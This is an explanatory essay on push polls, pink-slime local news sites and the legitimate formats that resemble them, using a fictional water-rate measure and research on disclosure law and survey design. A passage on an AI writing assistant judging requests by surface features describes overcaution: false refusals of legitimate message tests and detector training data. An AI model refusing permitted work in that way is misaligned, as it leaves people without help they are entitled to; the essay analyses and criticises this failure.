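# Legitimate formats that resemble disguised advocacy: branded explainers, message-testing surveys, satire, fiction and detector training data

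## Push polls, pink-slime news and the legitimate work that resembles them

Disguised advocacy is persuasion that hides its sponsor or purpose behind a format that people take to be neutral. Two American forms are push polls, which are mass political persuasion presented as opinion surveys, and pink-slime news, which is partisan or sponsored content presented as independent local reporting. Some legitimate work looks much like both. Campaigns run real surveys full of attack lines, comedians and novelists write fake news reports, and researchers generate imitation propaganda in bulk to train software to detect the real thing. An AI writing assistant may get requests for any of these, and it has to decide which ones to help with.

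### Push polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional association of US pollsters, issued a statement on push polls in 2007 and updated it in 2015. It defines them as telephone calls that are presented as research but aim to persuade large numbers of voters, with no interest in measuring opinion. By this definition, a survey that is merely badly made is not a push poll. A push-poll caller might ask, "Would you still support Smith if you knew that Smith had taken money from polluters?" The question itself delivers the message, and the caller has no use for the answer.

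A push poll relies on people's goodwill towards research. Someone who would hang up on a campaign volunteer may well stay on the line for a pollster. AAPOR also points out that people who resent such calls become less willing to answer genuine surveys later, which harms other survey researchers.

### Pink-slime news

*Pink Slime*, a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gives the fullest definition of pink-slime news. It defines the term as digital or print content that mimics independent local news, mainly to serve readers partisan material or launder a reputation, and whose backers are not open about their intent, authorship, ownership or funding. The definition excludes openly partisan journalism, as well as clickbait farms, which exist to make money.

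The name "pink slime" started with a food-industry whistleblower, who used it for the processed scrap meat that producers mixed into hamburgers. In 2012 another whistleblower applied it to the cheap local stories that a company called Journatic supplied to newspaper readers, some written by freelancers in the Philippines under fake bylines.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a slightly different definition. Its *Sad Milestone* (2024) counts outlets that pose as neutral local news but are backed by partisan groups or hostile governments. The inclusion of governments matters because 64 of the listed sites belonged to a pro-Russian network run by a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, with names like "The Boston Times". NewsGuard also lists Courier Newsroom, a progressive network that the Tow Center treats as a separate and less clear case.

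These sites rely on readers' assumptions about why a local paper prints a story. Readers expect the choice to depend on public interest and newsworthiness, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *“Pink Slime Journalism” and a history of media manipulation in America* (2024). Horne and Gruppi (2024) add in *NELA-PS* that Americans trust local news, but much of it is closing, which leaves gaps for imitators to fill.

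Padding propaganda with ordinary content is an old technique. In 1782 Benjamin Franklin printed a fake issue of a Boston newspaper to spread atrocity stories against the British, and gave it correct numbering, advertisements and a notice about a missing horse. The notice made the issue more believable because it had no propaganda value. Modern sites automate this padding. Lepird (2024), a thesis on these sites, describes them as largely filled with automated reports on community budgets, weather and sports, with the partisan articles as the main attraction.

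Some pink-slime sites publish no filler stories alongside the advocacy. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes the Kalamazoo Beacon, which billed itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan but had published only 16 stories, all about one Democratic candidate for the US House. The Beacon belonged to a network of 37 sites set up on a single day in September 2026, and NPR could not find out who created them. Ten of the sites at first carried the same leftover description, which called for "neutral third-person news style". When NPR asked chatbots 37 questions about candidates, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers and Google's Gemini cited it in none.

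### How many sites there are

NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) listed 1,202 sites in November 2022, compared with 1,230 daily newspapers. By June 2024 the sites outnumbered the dailies, 1,265 to 1,213. The newest count, from AFP's Spanish-language report *Sitios informativos partidistas irrumpen en legislativas en EE.UU* (September 2026), is 1,179 sites, 21 of them launched that year, and 937 dailies.

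The number of sites has fallen slightly since 2024, but the number of newspapers has fallen much faster, so the gap between them has widened from 52 to 242.

These totals are a weaker measure of influence than they seem. The Tow Center found that the vast majority of pink-slime sites belonged to one network, Metric Media, which had more than 1,100, so the national figure mostly reflects how many sites one operation keeps online. The Tow Center also says researchers know little about who reads them. Spending is probably a better sign of effort. AFP reports that two groups, one on the right and one on the left, together spent at least $801,500 promoting their content on Facebook and Instagram in the first eight months of 2026. Emily Bell, the Tow Center's director, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink Slime Never Went Away* (2025) that many at the centre had once thought the networks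 too diffuse and ineffective to rival independent journalism, but that the networks had not withered.

### Measure K and five pairs of requests

Suppose a city of 200,000 voters is deciding on Measure K, a fictional proposal to raise water rates to pay for new mains. A committee called Yes on K supports it. Disguised advocacy also occurs over real ballot measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy’s Amy Acton ad* (2026) mentions the California Courier, a site with ties to a conservative nonprofit, which ran Facebook advertisements criticising Proposition 50, a statewide redistricting measure.

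Suppose that people in the city ask an AI writing assistant for help. The committee may want a branded explainer, an account of the issue that it publishes openly under its own name. It may also want a message test, a survey that measures how voters react to possible campaign arguments, including negative ones. A comedian may want parody news, satire in the form of a news report that readers should recognise as a joke. A novelist may need a news report for a character to read. A researcher may want synthetic examples, texts that a language model writes, to train a detector, which is a classifier that flags texts of a given kind. Each of these formats has a deceptive counterpart.

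| Legitimate request | Deceptive counterpart |
|---|---|
| Explain Measure K for the Yes on K website, under the committee's name. | Explain Measure K as a story for a local news site, and leave the committee out of it. |
| Write a survey to test ten arguments for and against Measure K on 600 voters, harsh ones included. | Write three survey questions that make the opponents look corrupt, for calls to 50,000 voters. |
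| Write a joke news report in which the council votes to charge residents for rain. | Write a believable report that the council has secretly voted to ration water. |
| Write the report of a poisoned reservoir that the heroine of a novel reads over breakfast. | Write the same report for a neighbourhood group, to post as real. |
| Write 500 fake local news stories about Measure K to train a detector. | Write the same 500 stories to publish. |

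### Why surface features do not sort the pairs

Bias is a poor test for disguised advocacy, because honest explainers are biased too. Yes on K campaigns for a yes vote, and nobody expects its website to make the opponents' case. A pink-slime site can be less one-sided overall. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* (2026) examines TiffinOhio.net, one of more than sixty sites that resemble Ohio local news outlets but are run by partisan networks. Most of its content is republished from established newsrooms. Its original articles are largely critical of Republicans, and Democratic groups spent more than a million dollars on Facebook advertisements for its stories between early August and Election Day.

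Negative claims are no better as a test. AAPOR says that negative information about a candidate does not make a survey a push poll, because campaigns routinely test attacks before they use them. It adds that a fake poll can also be uniformly positive. The network that NPR examined mostly praised its own candidates, at length, and mentioned their opponents rarely and briefly.

News layout fails more simply, because the parody, the hoax, the novelist's report and the pink-slime story all have it. Finer features of the text work somewhat better, at least against the pink slime of a few years ago. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from Horne and Gruppi's collection with real local news. The pink-slime articles averaged about 9 sentences, compared with 23 for local news, and used a narrower vocabulary. They were also very repetitive, and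 removing near-duplicates shrank the pink-slime sample by 76% and the local news sample by 10%. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 89%, a measure that combines the share of target articles it catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

Then the researchers had language models rewrite the pink-slime articles to be longer, neutral in tone and more varied in wording. The score dropped to 48% on articles rewritten by GPT-4o-mini and to 50% on those rewritten by Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models by today's standards. Further training on rewritten articles recovered much of the loss. Still, much of what the classifier had learned to detect seems to have been signs of low-budget production, and a story about Measure K written by a current AI assistant would have few of them. The study also compared pink slime with ordinary local news, so it doesn't show whether any classifier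 could tell a pink-slime story from a signed explainer that makes the same points in the same words.

Falsehood might look like the safest test of all, and I think most people would reach for it first.

Accuracy is a poor test for telling these pairs apart, because pink-slime stories are often accurate, while parody and fiction are false by design. The pink-slime articles that NPR examined linked to sources for their claims, including congressional voting records and mainstream news reports, and an automated item about the weather leaves little room for lying. This is evidence about sourcing and subject matter, not a measured rate of accuracy, and there are serious exceptions. Legum (2026), in *Senate GOP's fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder*, describes an article in The North Carolinian, a site that the Senate Republicans' super PAC controls. The article tied a real murder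 to prison releases under Roy Cooper, North Carolina's former governor and the Democratic candidate for Senate. The murder took place in South Carolina, and the accused was a South Carolina man who had served his time there.

Volume, the remaining sign, is less useful for judging articles than surveys. Horne and Gruppi collected 7.9 million articles from 1,093 pink-slime sources over two and a half years, or about eight a day per source. Many ordinary newsrooms also automate stories, for instance on company earnings or earthquakes, and many of them tell readers so. The Kalamazoo Beacon carried out its deception with 16 articles, while a researcher training a detector may need thousands. For surveys, AAPOR treats a very large number of calls as a warning sign, but no one can tell from a questionnaire's wording how many people will hear it.

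### Four views of the difference

An assistant that judged requests by these features would refuse some legitimate ones and fulfill some harmful ones. It would refuse the message test because of the attack lines, and the detector data because it is fake news in bulk. Both would be false refusals, in which an AI system refuses a legitimate request because it looks like a harmful one. The assistant would also write the fake local news story, which can be calm, accurate and full of links.

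There are four main views of what to look at instead, and each is at its most convincing with a different format:

- The sponsor is named: a branded explainer is honest because readers can see who is talking and discount accordingly.
- Purpose and design are honest: a message test is legitimate because the campaign really wants the answers and has built the survey to get them.
- The pretence is open: parody and fiction deceive nobody, because the audience is in on it.
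- The use is controlled: synthetic propaganda does no harm as long as it stays with the people who are training the detector.

The views sometimes conflict over the same text. Legitimate polling firms often withhold the client's name from respondents because knowing it could bias the results. Anyone who holds that the sponsor must always be named has to explain why this practice is acceptable.

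## The view that the sponsor must be named: branded issue explainers

On the view that the sponsor must be named, the Yes on K explainer can focus on burst pipes, leave out the opponents' best points and still be honest, as long as the committee's name is on it. Readers then know what the committee wants and can treat the explainer's claims with more caution.

### Why the name matters

An example with invented figures shows how much the sponsor's name can matter. Suppose a voter thinks Measure K is equally likely to be a good plan or a bad one, and the city's independent newspaper would favour a good plan 80% of the time and a bad plan 30% of the time. If the voter reads an article in the newspaper supporting the measure, they should put the chance that the plan is good at about 73% (0.8 divided by the sum of 0.8 and 0.3). If the article comes from Yes on K, its support for the measure should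 leave the voter's estimate at 50%, since the committee would favour the measure either way. The facts in it may still persuade, but the voter has a reason to check them. By putting the article under a newspaper's name, the committee can raise the voter's estimate by 23 points even if every sentence in the article is true.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, reasons similarly. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016, first announced in December 2015) rests on the idea that knowing the source of a promotional message affects how much weight people give it and whether they engage with it. One FTC case concerned a bookseller that mailed an advertisement made to look like a torn-out magazine review, with a sticky note reading "Try this. It works! J." In another, from 1976, encyclopedia salesmen got into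 homes by posing as surveyors doing advertising research, which is close to what a push-poll caller does by phone.

A text can pass a fact-check and still be propaganda, so checking the facts is no substitute for knowing who wrote them. DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, found this in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) when studying Entorno Diario, a Pentagon-linked news site for Latin American readers. About 70% of the recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to show its role in the region favourably. A closer check of 42 articles found only one major factual error, a confusion between a Colombian gang and a Mexican cartel.

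The slant came from which stories the site chose and which facts it put side by side. One article linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the victim had to go to one further away. The murder and the delay were both real. Some readers on X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check the site's posts. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the individual claims but never identified the US government as the funder.

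### What a disclosure has to tell, and where

A sponsor's name can satisfy a disclosure rule while giving readers almost no information about who is behind an advertisement. In 2022 an outlet called the Main Street Sentinel ran Facebook advertisements in Michigan with the label "paid for by the Main Street Sentinel". Alba (2022), in *Meta is making millions off political ads from fake ‘pink slime’ newsrooms*, cites a finding by the news site Axios that the outlet's listed publisher was a company formed that February and connected to a Democratic strategist. Its other investors were unknown. Meta, which owns Facebook, required a "paid for" line on political advertisements but let the sites write their own. According to the Tow Center, the Sentinel spent around $1.4 million on Facebook advertisements and disappeared after less than a year.

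So a useful disclosure has to name the people who are really paying and make clear who controls the text. FTC staff warn in a guide for businesses that readers may take "Sponsored by X" to mean that X paid for the content but did not create or influence it. A committee that wrote every word should therefore use something like "Written and paid for by Yes on K". Readers also need to know what the sponsor wants. The name "Yes on K" makes that clear, but a committee called Neighbours for Reliable Water could be on either side and would need to say which.

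FTC staff say the best place for the label is immediately in front of or above the headline. Readers scrolling through a feed may click before they reach a label below the item, and they tend to miss one on the right. A label that appears only after the click is too late, since the false impression has already brought the reader in. The staff also want advertisers to keep the label attached when others republish the piece.

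A byline can disclose the sponsor if it names the committee, but "Staff" or an unknown freelancer's name would hide it. An "about" page is much weaker, because readers have to look for it, and most of those who do probably suspect something already. The FTC's final test is whether readers recognise the advertisement as one, and finding that out takes experiments.

### Measure K in three versions

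Suppose the Yes on K committee has an 800-word explainer ready that begins, "Measure K would add $9 a month to the typical household's water bill. The money would replace 120 miles of mains, some of them a century old." Every sentence in the explainer is true, and the committee could publish it in three ways.

| Version | What readers see first | Where the committee's name appears |
|---|---|---|
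| Sponsor in the headline | "Yes on K: what $9 a month would buy", under the line "Written and paid for by the Yes on K committee" | Above the headline and in it |
| Sponsor in the footer | "What $9 a month would buy" | In small type after the last paragraph |
| Invented newspaper | "The Riverbend Lantern", then "What $9 a month would buy", by "Staff reporter" | Nowhere |

On this view, an explainer that names the committee in its headline is honest, however partisan it is. The disclosure is also fairly likely to stay with the explainer when people share it, because anyone who shares the headline shares the committee's name.

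The footer version is harder to judge because much depends on the rest of the page. Readers learn who wrote it only after taking in the whole argument, and many who stop early never find out. If the committee's banner runs across the top, the footer hardly matters. On a bare page titled "Measure K Facts", the footer is the only sign that the facts come from one side, and most readers will see it too late to discount them. That page is deceptive in practice, even though the committee can truthfully say that the page names it.

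The Riverbend Lantern is deceptive without qualification, even though its text is identical. Adding a footer would not fully fix this. In 1967 the FTC warned that an advertisement could copy a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" would be "meaningless and incapable of curing the deception". Readers will already have inferred from the title that a newspaper is speaking, and small print at the bottom would have to contradict that. The committee can keep the newspaper format if it calls its leaflet "The Yes on K Gazette".

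### The rules and their present state

US federal law applies this view through "Paid for by" disclaimers. The Federal Election Commission administers the rules and sets them out in *Advertising and disclaimers*. Political committees must put a disclaimer on their public advertising, websites and mass emails. Other groups need one when they expressly advocate for or against a federal candidate, or ask for contributions. A group acting without a candidate's authorisation must give its full name and a street address, telephone number or web address.

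The disclaimer must be "clear and conspicuous", which rules out one that readers could easily overlook. Online, readers must be able to see it without clicking. If it would fill more than a quarter of a small advertisement, the sponsor may shorten it to the payer's name and put the rest one click away. The rules for print are looser, and a leaflet of several pages can carry the disclaimer in a readable box on the last page. FTC staff would be unlikely to accept that placement for a commercial advertisement that looked like news. Measure K is a local question with no federal candidate, so state or local rules would apply instead of these.

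The FEC cannot currently enforce any of this. It needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a fine, and it has had fewer than four since May 2025. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), it has resolved no enforcement cases since then, and its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Adav Noti, a former top lawyer at the agency, described the result as "sort of blanket impunity for lawbreaking".

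On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee sent two Republican nominees for the Federal Election Commission to the full Senate, and Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, considers their confirmation likely. That would restore the commission's quorum, but nearly a third of the waiting cases are already close to the five-year limit for bringing them.

The FTC's approach would suit pink-slime news well, because the agency judges a format by the overall impression it gives and can act when it misleads even a significant minority of reasonable people. The agency has pursued fake news sites on which a supposed reporter tested weight-loss pills, including a case where some pages carried the word "Advertorial" in small print. But the policy covers only commercial speech, so it would apply to a company that used the Riverbend Lantern to sell water filters but not to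 a committee that used it to win votes.

The European Union has gone further with its *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The regulation covers newspapers as well as online platforms, and the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* confirms that it also applies to local politics. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, defines the sponsor as whoever requests the advertisement.

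According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, each advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and any election, referendum or law that the advertisement concerns. It must also say whether the publisher is targeting it at particular people. A longer notice states the sums involved and whether the money comes from inside or outside the EU. A European version of the Main Street Sentinel would have had to disclose who ultimately controlled it as well as its own name.

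### Disputed outlets

Disclosure rules are least certain where political money pays for actual reporting. US campaign-finance law exempts news stories, commentary and editorials from its spending and reporting rules, unless a party, a political committee or a candidate owns or controls the outlet. The exemption can cover an outlet owned by a political nonprofit, but it seems not to cover The North Carolinian, which a super PAC controls.

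A 2020 complaint to the FEC alleged that the sites run by Courier Newsroom, a progressive network, "pose as local newspapers and use nondescript names". Courier's majority owner was Acronym, a political nonprofit, and Tara McGowan was chief executive of both. Courier acknowledged its progressive viewpoint but claimed a firewall between the two organisations. The FEC dismissed the complaint in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) because Courier regularly published news on political and other subjects and had hired experienced journalists.

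Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022) reported that the vote was 6–0. A Courier spokesperson called the complaint "partisan" and "frivolous". Caitlin Sutherland, who directs the group that filed it, still called Courier "a liberal dark money group".

The ruling does not settle whether Courier's sites are disguised, because the FEC had no need to ask whether a Michigan reader of The Gander, one of those sites, would know who owned it. Nor does the FEC consider an outlet's viewpoint when deciding whether it belongs to the press. The exemption is deliberately broad. In a statement on complaints against NPR and the Washington Post, FEC commissioners said there was "no question" that such organisations spend money to influence elections, and that Congress had chosen to protect them anyway.

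Courier has changed how it describes itself. In 2020 its editor in chief spoke of "transparently progressive local reporting". Its "about" page described a "left-leaning" network until at least late August 2023, but the Tow Center found that by 20 September the term had changed to "pro-Democracy". The newer label makes it harder for a reader to tell which party the site favours.

When NewsGuard grouped Courier with pink-slime sites in 2022, McGowan replied that "old guard media elites have decided to paint us with the same broad brush" and that Courier was trying to inform people who were "being inundated with disinformation online". This reply defends Courier's purpose and journalism, but it doesn't address NewsGuard's complaint that Courier's Facebook advertisements hid its ties to partisan donors. On the sponsor-disclosure view, Courier does reasonably well on its national website and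 worse in the feeds where it paid to reach voters.

Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, has defended States Newsroom, another network on NewsGuard's list. In TechNewsWorld's *‘Pink Slime’ Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web*, Kennedy said that calling the network pink slime "seems like a stretch", because a project can produce reliable news and still have some undisclosed partisan funding. Kennedy allowed that the network should perhaps be more open, but said "that doesn't mean it produces nothing of value".

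Kennedy is right that the term "pink slime" lumps together very different work. But a reader deciding how far to trust a story about a governor would want to know who paid for it as well as how good the reporting is. Readers have good reason to care about the funding, since the same article cites a 2023 study by Courier in which people who received its political newsletters increased their support for Democratic candidates by five percentage points.

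Restoration News is open about its owner. It calls itself the news source for the "America First movement" and is funded by Restoration of America, a conservative nonprofit that took in more than $75 million in 2024. The Tow Center investigation *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit’s ‘Newsroom’* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) still groups it with pink slime. That is hard to reconcile with the Tow Center's own definition, which requires backers to conceal something.

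The site's purpose supports the label better than its ownership does. In a public reply to the investigators, the site said that it "simply reports on the legitimate stories the Left refuses to cover", but one of its donation pages promises "a Permanent Campaign to defeat the radical Left".

The more serious lapse is that Victoria Manning did not mention being on the Virginia Beach school board when writing about a school in the city that had called off a talk by the speaker Omekongo Dibinga. Dibinga told the investigators that the school's principal had blamed board members for the cancellation. Manning's biography on the site lists eight years on a school board but doesn't name the board.

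Dan Curry, the site's chief strategy officer, answered that Manning had "made no secret of her affiliation with the Virginia Beach School Board". Even if that's true, a reader of that story would have had to learn of it elsewhere. When the investigators asked about ethical guidelines, Curry wrote, "We don't answer to some empty code. We answer to God". Readers who know that Restoration News is conservative can discount its politics, but they still won't know that a writer may have had a part in the events reported.

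Disclosure weakened over time on the Pentagon-linked sites that DiResta studied. The first sites, from about 2008, openly acknowledged that the US military sponsored them. Later sites still named US Central Command, but usually on "about" pages, while readers mostly found the articles through social media.

Two sites that started in 2023, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, identify their sponsor only as a media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". Their social media profiles carried no disclosure. The sites belong to a network of seven whose main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views, apparently through paid promotion. DiResta found only one user who identified the US government as the funder. Another suspected that Al-Fassel was propaganda but attributed it to Israel.

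The line about the US budget is accurate and better than nothing, but it leaves out the military and appears where few of those millions of viewers would see it. The sites look like regional news outlets, so for someone who sees only a promoted post, the effect is much the same as no disclosure.

The California Courier, which critics have not linked to Courier Newsroom's network, discloses even less about who is behind it. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* found nothing on the site about its owners or funders, although its Facebook page reads, "Our mission is transparency". Most of its articles have no named author. One of the few named writers makes content for the conservative Lincoln Media Foundation, according to his social media profile, and the site promoted a documentary from the foundation an hour after the foundation did. Similar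 sites in other states disclosed that they were Lincoln Media projects, but only deep in their privacy policies.

None of the people involved replied to The Markup's questions. The site also shares its name with a 67-year-old newspaper for Armenian Californians. Harut Sassounian, who owns the older paper, had not heard of the other Courier until a reporter called. "It's not pleasant to have our name used by someone else," Sassounian said. The site is like the Riverbend Lantern, but with the name of a real newspaper, and it is the easiest of these outlets to condemn under the view that sponsors must be named.

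### When a named sponsor misleads

A text can name its sponsor and still mislead readers. If the city's engineers had also priced a smaller repair plan at $5 a month, Yes on K could mislead readers by leaving that plan out of its signed explainer. The committee could also mislead them by writing that the tap water contained dangerous amounts of lead when tests had found none.

The Main Street Sentinel did something similar to the first. One of its advertisements accurately quoted Tudor Dixon, the Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, on abortion, but the article left out that her preferred ban made an exception to save the mother's life, as Alba reported. Naming the Sentinel's backers would not have corrected that omission.

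Defenders of the view can reply that concealing the speaker and misinforming the reader are separate faults, and that a rule against the first needn't prevent the second. The FTC also treats them separately. It considers a disguised advertisement deceptive even if every claim in it is true. FTC staff see no need to label a billboard inside a video game, because players can tell it is an advertisement, but the advertiser is still liable for any false claim on it.

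The reply is convincing for outright falsehoods. If Yes on K lies about lead under its own name, the city's water department can correct it by name and voters can blame it for the lie.

The argument is less convincing for omissions. A reader who distrusts Yes on K still doesn't learn that the $5 plan exists. At best, the committee's name prompts the reader to check the other side's case, and an organised No on K campaign would have every reason to mention the cheaper plan. If nobody has organised against the measure, the reader has no opposing campaign to consult. An explainer therefore needs a visible sponsor to be honest, but readers may also need to hear from an opponent to be well informed. The requirement does not apply to surveys, where pollsters often have good reason to withhold the client's name.

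## The view that purpose and design decide: message-testing surveys

When the Yes on K committee hires a polling firm, the interviewers will probably not tell voters who is paying. AAPOR accepts this because knowing the sponsor could bias the results, but it expects interviewers to name their call centre at the start.

Suppose voters divide evenly on Measure K, and 10% of each side agree to an interview when the caller names only the research firm. The poll should then find about 50% support. If the caller instead opens with "I'm calling for Yes on K", fewer opponents will agree, say 8%, while supporters still agree at 10%. The poll will now find about 56% support, and the committee may think it is comfortably ahead when it is tied. Calling more people wouldn't remove this bias, because opponents would still agree less often than supporters.

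A rule that sponsors must always give their names would therefore spoil a lot of honest research. On the purpose-and-design view, legitimacy depends instead on whether the committee wants the answers and has paid for a survey that can supply them.

The firm might satisfy both views by naming its client after the last question. The name could no longer affect the answers, and respondents could then discount the arguments they had just heard. AAPOR's criteria do not include this, and campaigns have a reason to resist it, since opponents who learned the name would know which attacks to expect.

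### AAPOR's criteria

Nobody can observe a caller's purpose over the phone, so AAPOR lists features that usually go with honest or dishonest calls. The table below combines its list with two other sources. The call lengths come from a 1996 letter from 31 pollsters to the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), reproduced in the AAPC's *Statement on Push Polling*. The Insights Association, a trade body for the research industry, says that push polls skip personal questions.

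| Feature | Message test | Push poll |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's name | The call centre's real name, at the start | No name or an invented one |
| Questions | More than a few, usually about several candidates or both sides of an issue | One or a few, all about one candidate or issue |
| Personal details | Age, education and party, usually near the end | None |
| Selection | A random sample of voters | No random sample |
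| Number of people | Typically 400 to 1,500 | Often many thousands |
| Length | From 5 minutes to more than 30 | 30 to 60 seconds |

Most of the features in the middle column cost money that is wasted unless somebody analyses the answers. The committee can't learn that burst pipes worry homeowners more than renters unless the interviewer asks who owns a home. A caller who only wants to spread a message has no reason to pay for the extra minute of questions.

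AAPOR warns that its criteria "apply most of the time, but exceptions will arise", and encourages reporters to investigate what the calls were really for. A dishonest caller could also read the criteria and add a question about age to make the call look like a real survey.

A survey can meet the criteria and still be unethical. AAPOR wants message tests judged like any other poll, by whether they include false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly and respectfully. The Insights Association, however, says that serious polls can contain "explosive or even incorrect information" without becoming advocacy. Both can be right, since AAPOR is talking about ethics and the Insights Association is talking about definitions. If Yes on K tests a false claim about lead in the water on 800 people, it is still running a survey, but its interviewers are lying to respondents who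 trusted them.

### What 40,000 calls would add

Suppose the committee polls 800 voters about Measure K. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the sample size. That is about 3.5 percentage points for 800 people and about 0.5 for 40,000.

No campaign needs that much precision. Yes on K would print the same leaflets whether its support was 52% or 52.4%, and opinion could easily shift by more than 0.4 points before the vote.

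The extra calls persuade many more people. If a message changes the minds of 2% of those who hear it, the poll shifts 16 voters and the 40,000 calls shift 800. The number of people persuaded grows in proportion to the number of calls, while precision grows only with the square root of that number. If half of the city's 200,000 voters turned out, 800 people switching from no to yes would change the margin by 1.6 points.

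Call length fits the same pattern. At 15 minutes each, 800 interviews take 200 hours and 40,000 would take 10,000 hours. Cutting the calls to 45 seconds reduces the time for 40,000 to 500 hours. A push pollster with a limited budget therefore has to drop nearly everything except the message.

### Why a large sample can be honest

The size test works for measuring how many people support Measure K but works badly for comparing two messages, which is often the purpose of a message test.

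Suppose the firm assigns people at random to hear either an argument about burst pipes or one about clean water, and then asks how they would vote. To detect a difference between shares p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference four times out of five. If one message produces 50% support and the other 52%, the test needs about 9,800 people per group, or 19,600 in all.

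A poll of 800 people, split into two groups of 400, could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points or more. A poll of 1,500, the top of AAPOR's usual range, would still need a gap of about 7 points. Few pairs of messages are likely to differ by that much.

Campaigns often avoid this problem by reading every message to every respondent and asking whether it makes them more or less likely to support a candidate. This is cheaper, but it relies on people knowing what would change their minds. A firm can also ask for voting intentions before and after the message. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number of respondents needed drops by 64%, to about 3,500 per group, still far more than 1,500.

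Academics do run studies on this scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, which found seven language models more persuasive on political issues than standard campaign advertisements. Anyone who judged by the number of participants alone would classify this research as push polling.

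For Measure K, a sample of 19,600 would include nearly a tenth of the city's voters. If the test swayed 2% of them, that would be about 390 people. A firm that only wanted the results could recruit people in other cities with old water mains. If the committee insisted on using local voters, its motives would look more doubtful.

Better evidence comes from random assignment, recorded answers and a planned analysis. Random assignment is especially telling because a push pollster with a strong attack line would want everyone to hear it, while a researcher deliberately gives half the sample a different message or none at all.

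A plan that the firm wrote before the first call is also useful evidence, particularly if it covers what the committee will do with each possible result. A push pollster has no use for a sentence like "If clean water wins by 3 points, it goes on the leaflet." Plans can be faked too, though someone would have to make the effort to write one in advance.

### The Roem poll

In October 2017 Danica Roem, a transgender Democrat running for Virginia's House of Delegates, complained about an "anti-transgender robo push poll". Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* argues that it was an ordinary survey. The firm Revily had interviewed 341 likely voters for the American Principles Project, a conservative group that opposed Roem.

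The first four questions covered respondents' likelihood of voting, their ratings of President Trump and Virginia's governor, and the race, in which Roem's opponent, Bob Marshall, led by 46% to 44%. The next six each described a policy position that the group attributed to Roem and asked whether it made the respondent more or less likely to support her. The group published the message questions and results within a week and later released the full survey to reporters.

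The sample was slightly too small by AAPOR's guide, and its margin of error was about 5.3 points. But 341 interviews seem too few for mass persuasion in a district where between 10,000 and 35,000 people might vote. Even if the questions had swayed 2% of respondents, that would have been about seven people. The callers also reached several Roem supporters, whom a group trying to stir up conservatives would have had little reason to call.

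The complaint that the survey tested attacks only on Roem is stronger, since AAPOR says message tests usually mention more than one candidate or both sides. Supporters of Bernie Sanders had made a similar complaint in 2016 about a Nevada poll that tested criticisms of him but none of Hillary Clinton. Pollsters with no stake in that race told the column's author that balance isn't always necessary, and that adding messages can spoil later answers because respondents have already heard so much.

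Their answer justifies the design convincingly, because a group that plans to attack only Roem needs to test only attacks on Roem. But it doesn't show whether the six descriptions were fair to her, and a respondent who heard a distorted one would have been no better off because the sample was small.

### Push-poll laws

New Hampshire's law against push polls ended up penalising ordinary pollsters. It required push pollsters to say who was behind a call, but its definition of push polling covered almost any campaign survey asking about an opponent's record. The Insights Association's *New Hampshire Safe for Real Research as Governor Signs Push Poll Fix* (2014) reports that supposed violations cost one firm $20,000 in 2010 and another $15,000 in 2012, and that some researchers said they would stop political polling in the state. The association had lobbied against the law, so it had an interest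 in stressing the damage.

The state also pursued the campaign of Charlie Bass, a Republican congressman, over how callers had described the sponsor of a 400-person survey. Steve Koczela, a pollster, wrote in CommonWealth Beacon's *New Hampshire push poll law gets it wrong* that the campaign faced fines of up to $400,000, or $1,000 a call. He objected that the law treated the campaign like the "shadowy operators" it should have targeted.

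Legislators rewrote the definition in 2014 and later extended it beyond telephone calls. Under the current text, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions*, a push poll has to meet all of these conditions:

- The messages, in any medium, support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure.
- The questions convey information about the character, status or record of opposing candidates.
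- Voters would probably take the contact for an independent survey, and it belongs to a series with more than a set number of contacts under two minutes long. The number is 2,000 for federal and governor's races, 500 for city elections and 200 for state representatives.
- The purpose is something other than genuine research.

The law counts message testing as genuine research and describes it as studying how "randomly-selected individuals react to positive or negative information". This is close to the purpose-and-design view and much better than the old wording, but a caller could still avoid the definition by making each call last two minutes and five seconds.

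Measure K would expose another gap in the law. The first condition mentions ballot measures, but the second covers only questions about candidates, so 40,000 misleading calls about water rates would seem to fall outside the law as written.

Anyone who meets the definition must tell voters that the call is a "paid political advertisement" and name the caller, the payer and the candidate involved, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Identification Required*. The state now requires advocates, but not researchers, to name the sponsor.

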